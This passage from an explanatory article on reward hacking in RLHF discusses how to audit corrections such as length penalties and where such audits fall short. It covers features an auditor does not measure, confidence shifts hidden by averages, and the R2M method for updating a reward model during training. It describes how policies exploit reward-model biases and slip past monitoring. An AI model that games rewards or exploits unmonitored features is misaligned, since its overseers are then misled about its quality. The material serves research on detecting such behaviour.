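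Obtaining the averages takes a lot of compute because developers have to optimize two policies for each correction they test. The paper recommends repeating this with at least two reference policies from different model families. Best-of-N takes less compute than training but only approximates it. The recommended minimum is to track length, confidence and sycophancy. If true reward falls, developers should also try weaker versions of the correction, because a partial correction may work where the full one overshoots. In the overcorrection row of the four-policy table, though, even a weak correction lowers true reward.

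Someone also has to measure true reward or find a stand-in for it. The length-penalty experiment used TriviaQA accuracy as the stand-in. If it had used MMLU accuracy, the same policies would have shown no harm.

This method can show at most that no substitution occurred among the features the auditor measured, and few auditors would think to measure something like the number of triple spaces. Automated searches such as RewardExplainer can suggest candidates, but they also start from a fixed set of responses and may miss behavior that appears only after training. Because the method compares averages, it would also miss a policy that became more confident when wrong and equally less confident when right, unless the auditor also checked how well confidence tracks correctness.

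A fall in true reward would still reveal harm from an unlisted feature, but the auditor might mistake the fall for overcorrection and weaken the penalty. An unlisted feature that does no measurable harm would go unnoticed, and later training could exploit it further.

### Updating the reward model during training

Developers can also monitor for reward hacking during reinforcement learning. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) offers a diagnostic they can use to tune training settings or stop early. Stopping early limits how far the policy moves from its reference, much like a larger β, but it doesn't fix the reward model's errors.

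Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, instead update part of the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's own internal states. A small attention module summarizes those states as a vector ĥ, which R2M mixes with the reward model's usual embedding h:

h_final = (1 − ω) ĥ + ω h

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls to a set minimum during training, so the reward depends increasingly on the policy's states. After each policy update, R2M trains only the attention module and the reward head. The language model inside the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the amount of computation low.

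R2M needs no new human labels. For each prompt, it takes the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, treats them as preferred and rejected, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second term widens the score differences within each group of responses, because the scores become nearly identical late in training.

R2M labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one, so its labels can't correct a bias that the reward model already has. For example, a reward head with weights (1, 1) on quality and length gives 2.2 to a poor, long answer at (0.2, 2) and 1 to a good, short answer at (1, 0). If these are the highest and lowest scores, R2M labels the long answer as preferred, and the training step moves the weights along (−0.8, 2), toward length and away from quality. A human label favoring the good answer would move them the other way. Even fresh,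 correct labels may not be enough, since the robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments still performed poorly after 50 rounds of such labels.

The policy's internal states may still supply information that the reward model lacked. Huang and colleagues found that, in the policy's deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar states than responses with different labels. Adding R2M to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, by 5.2 to 8.0 points and the length-corrected win rate by 2.9 to 6.1 points. The length-corrected gain suggests that R2M did more than reinforce a preference for long answers, although the larger uncorrected gain may mean that answers also got longer.
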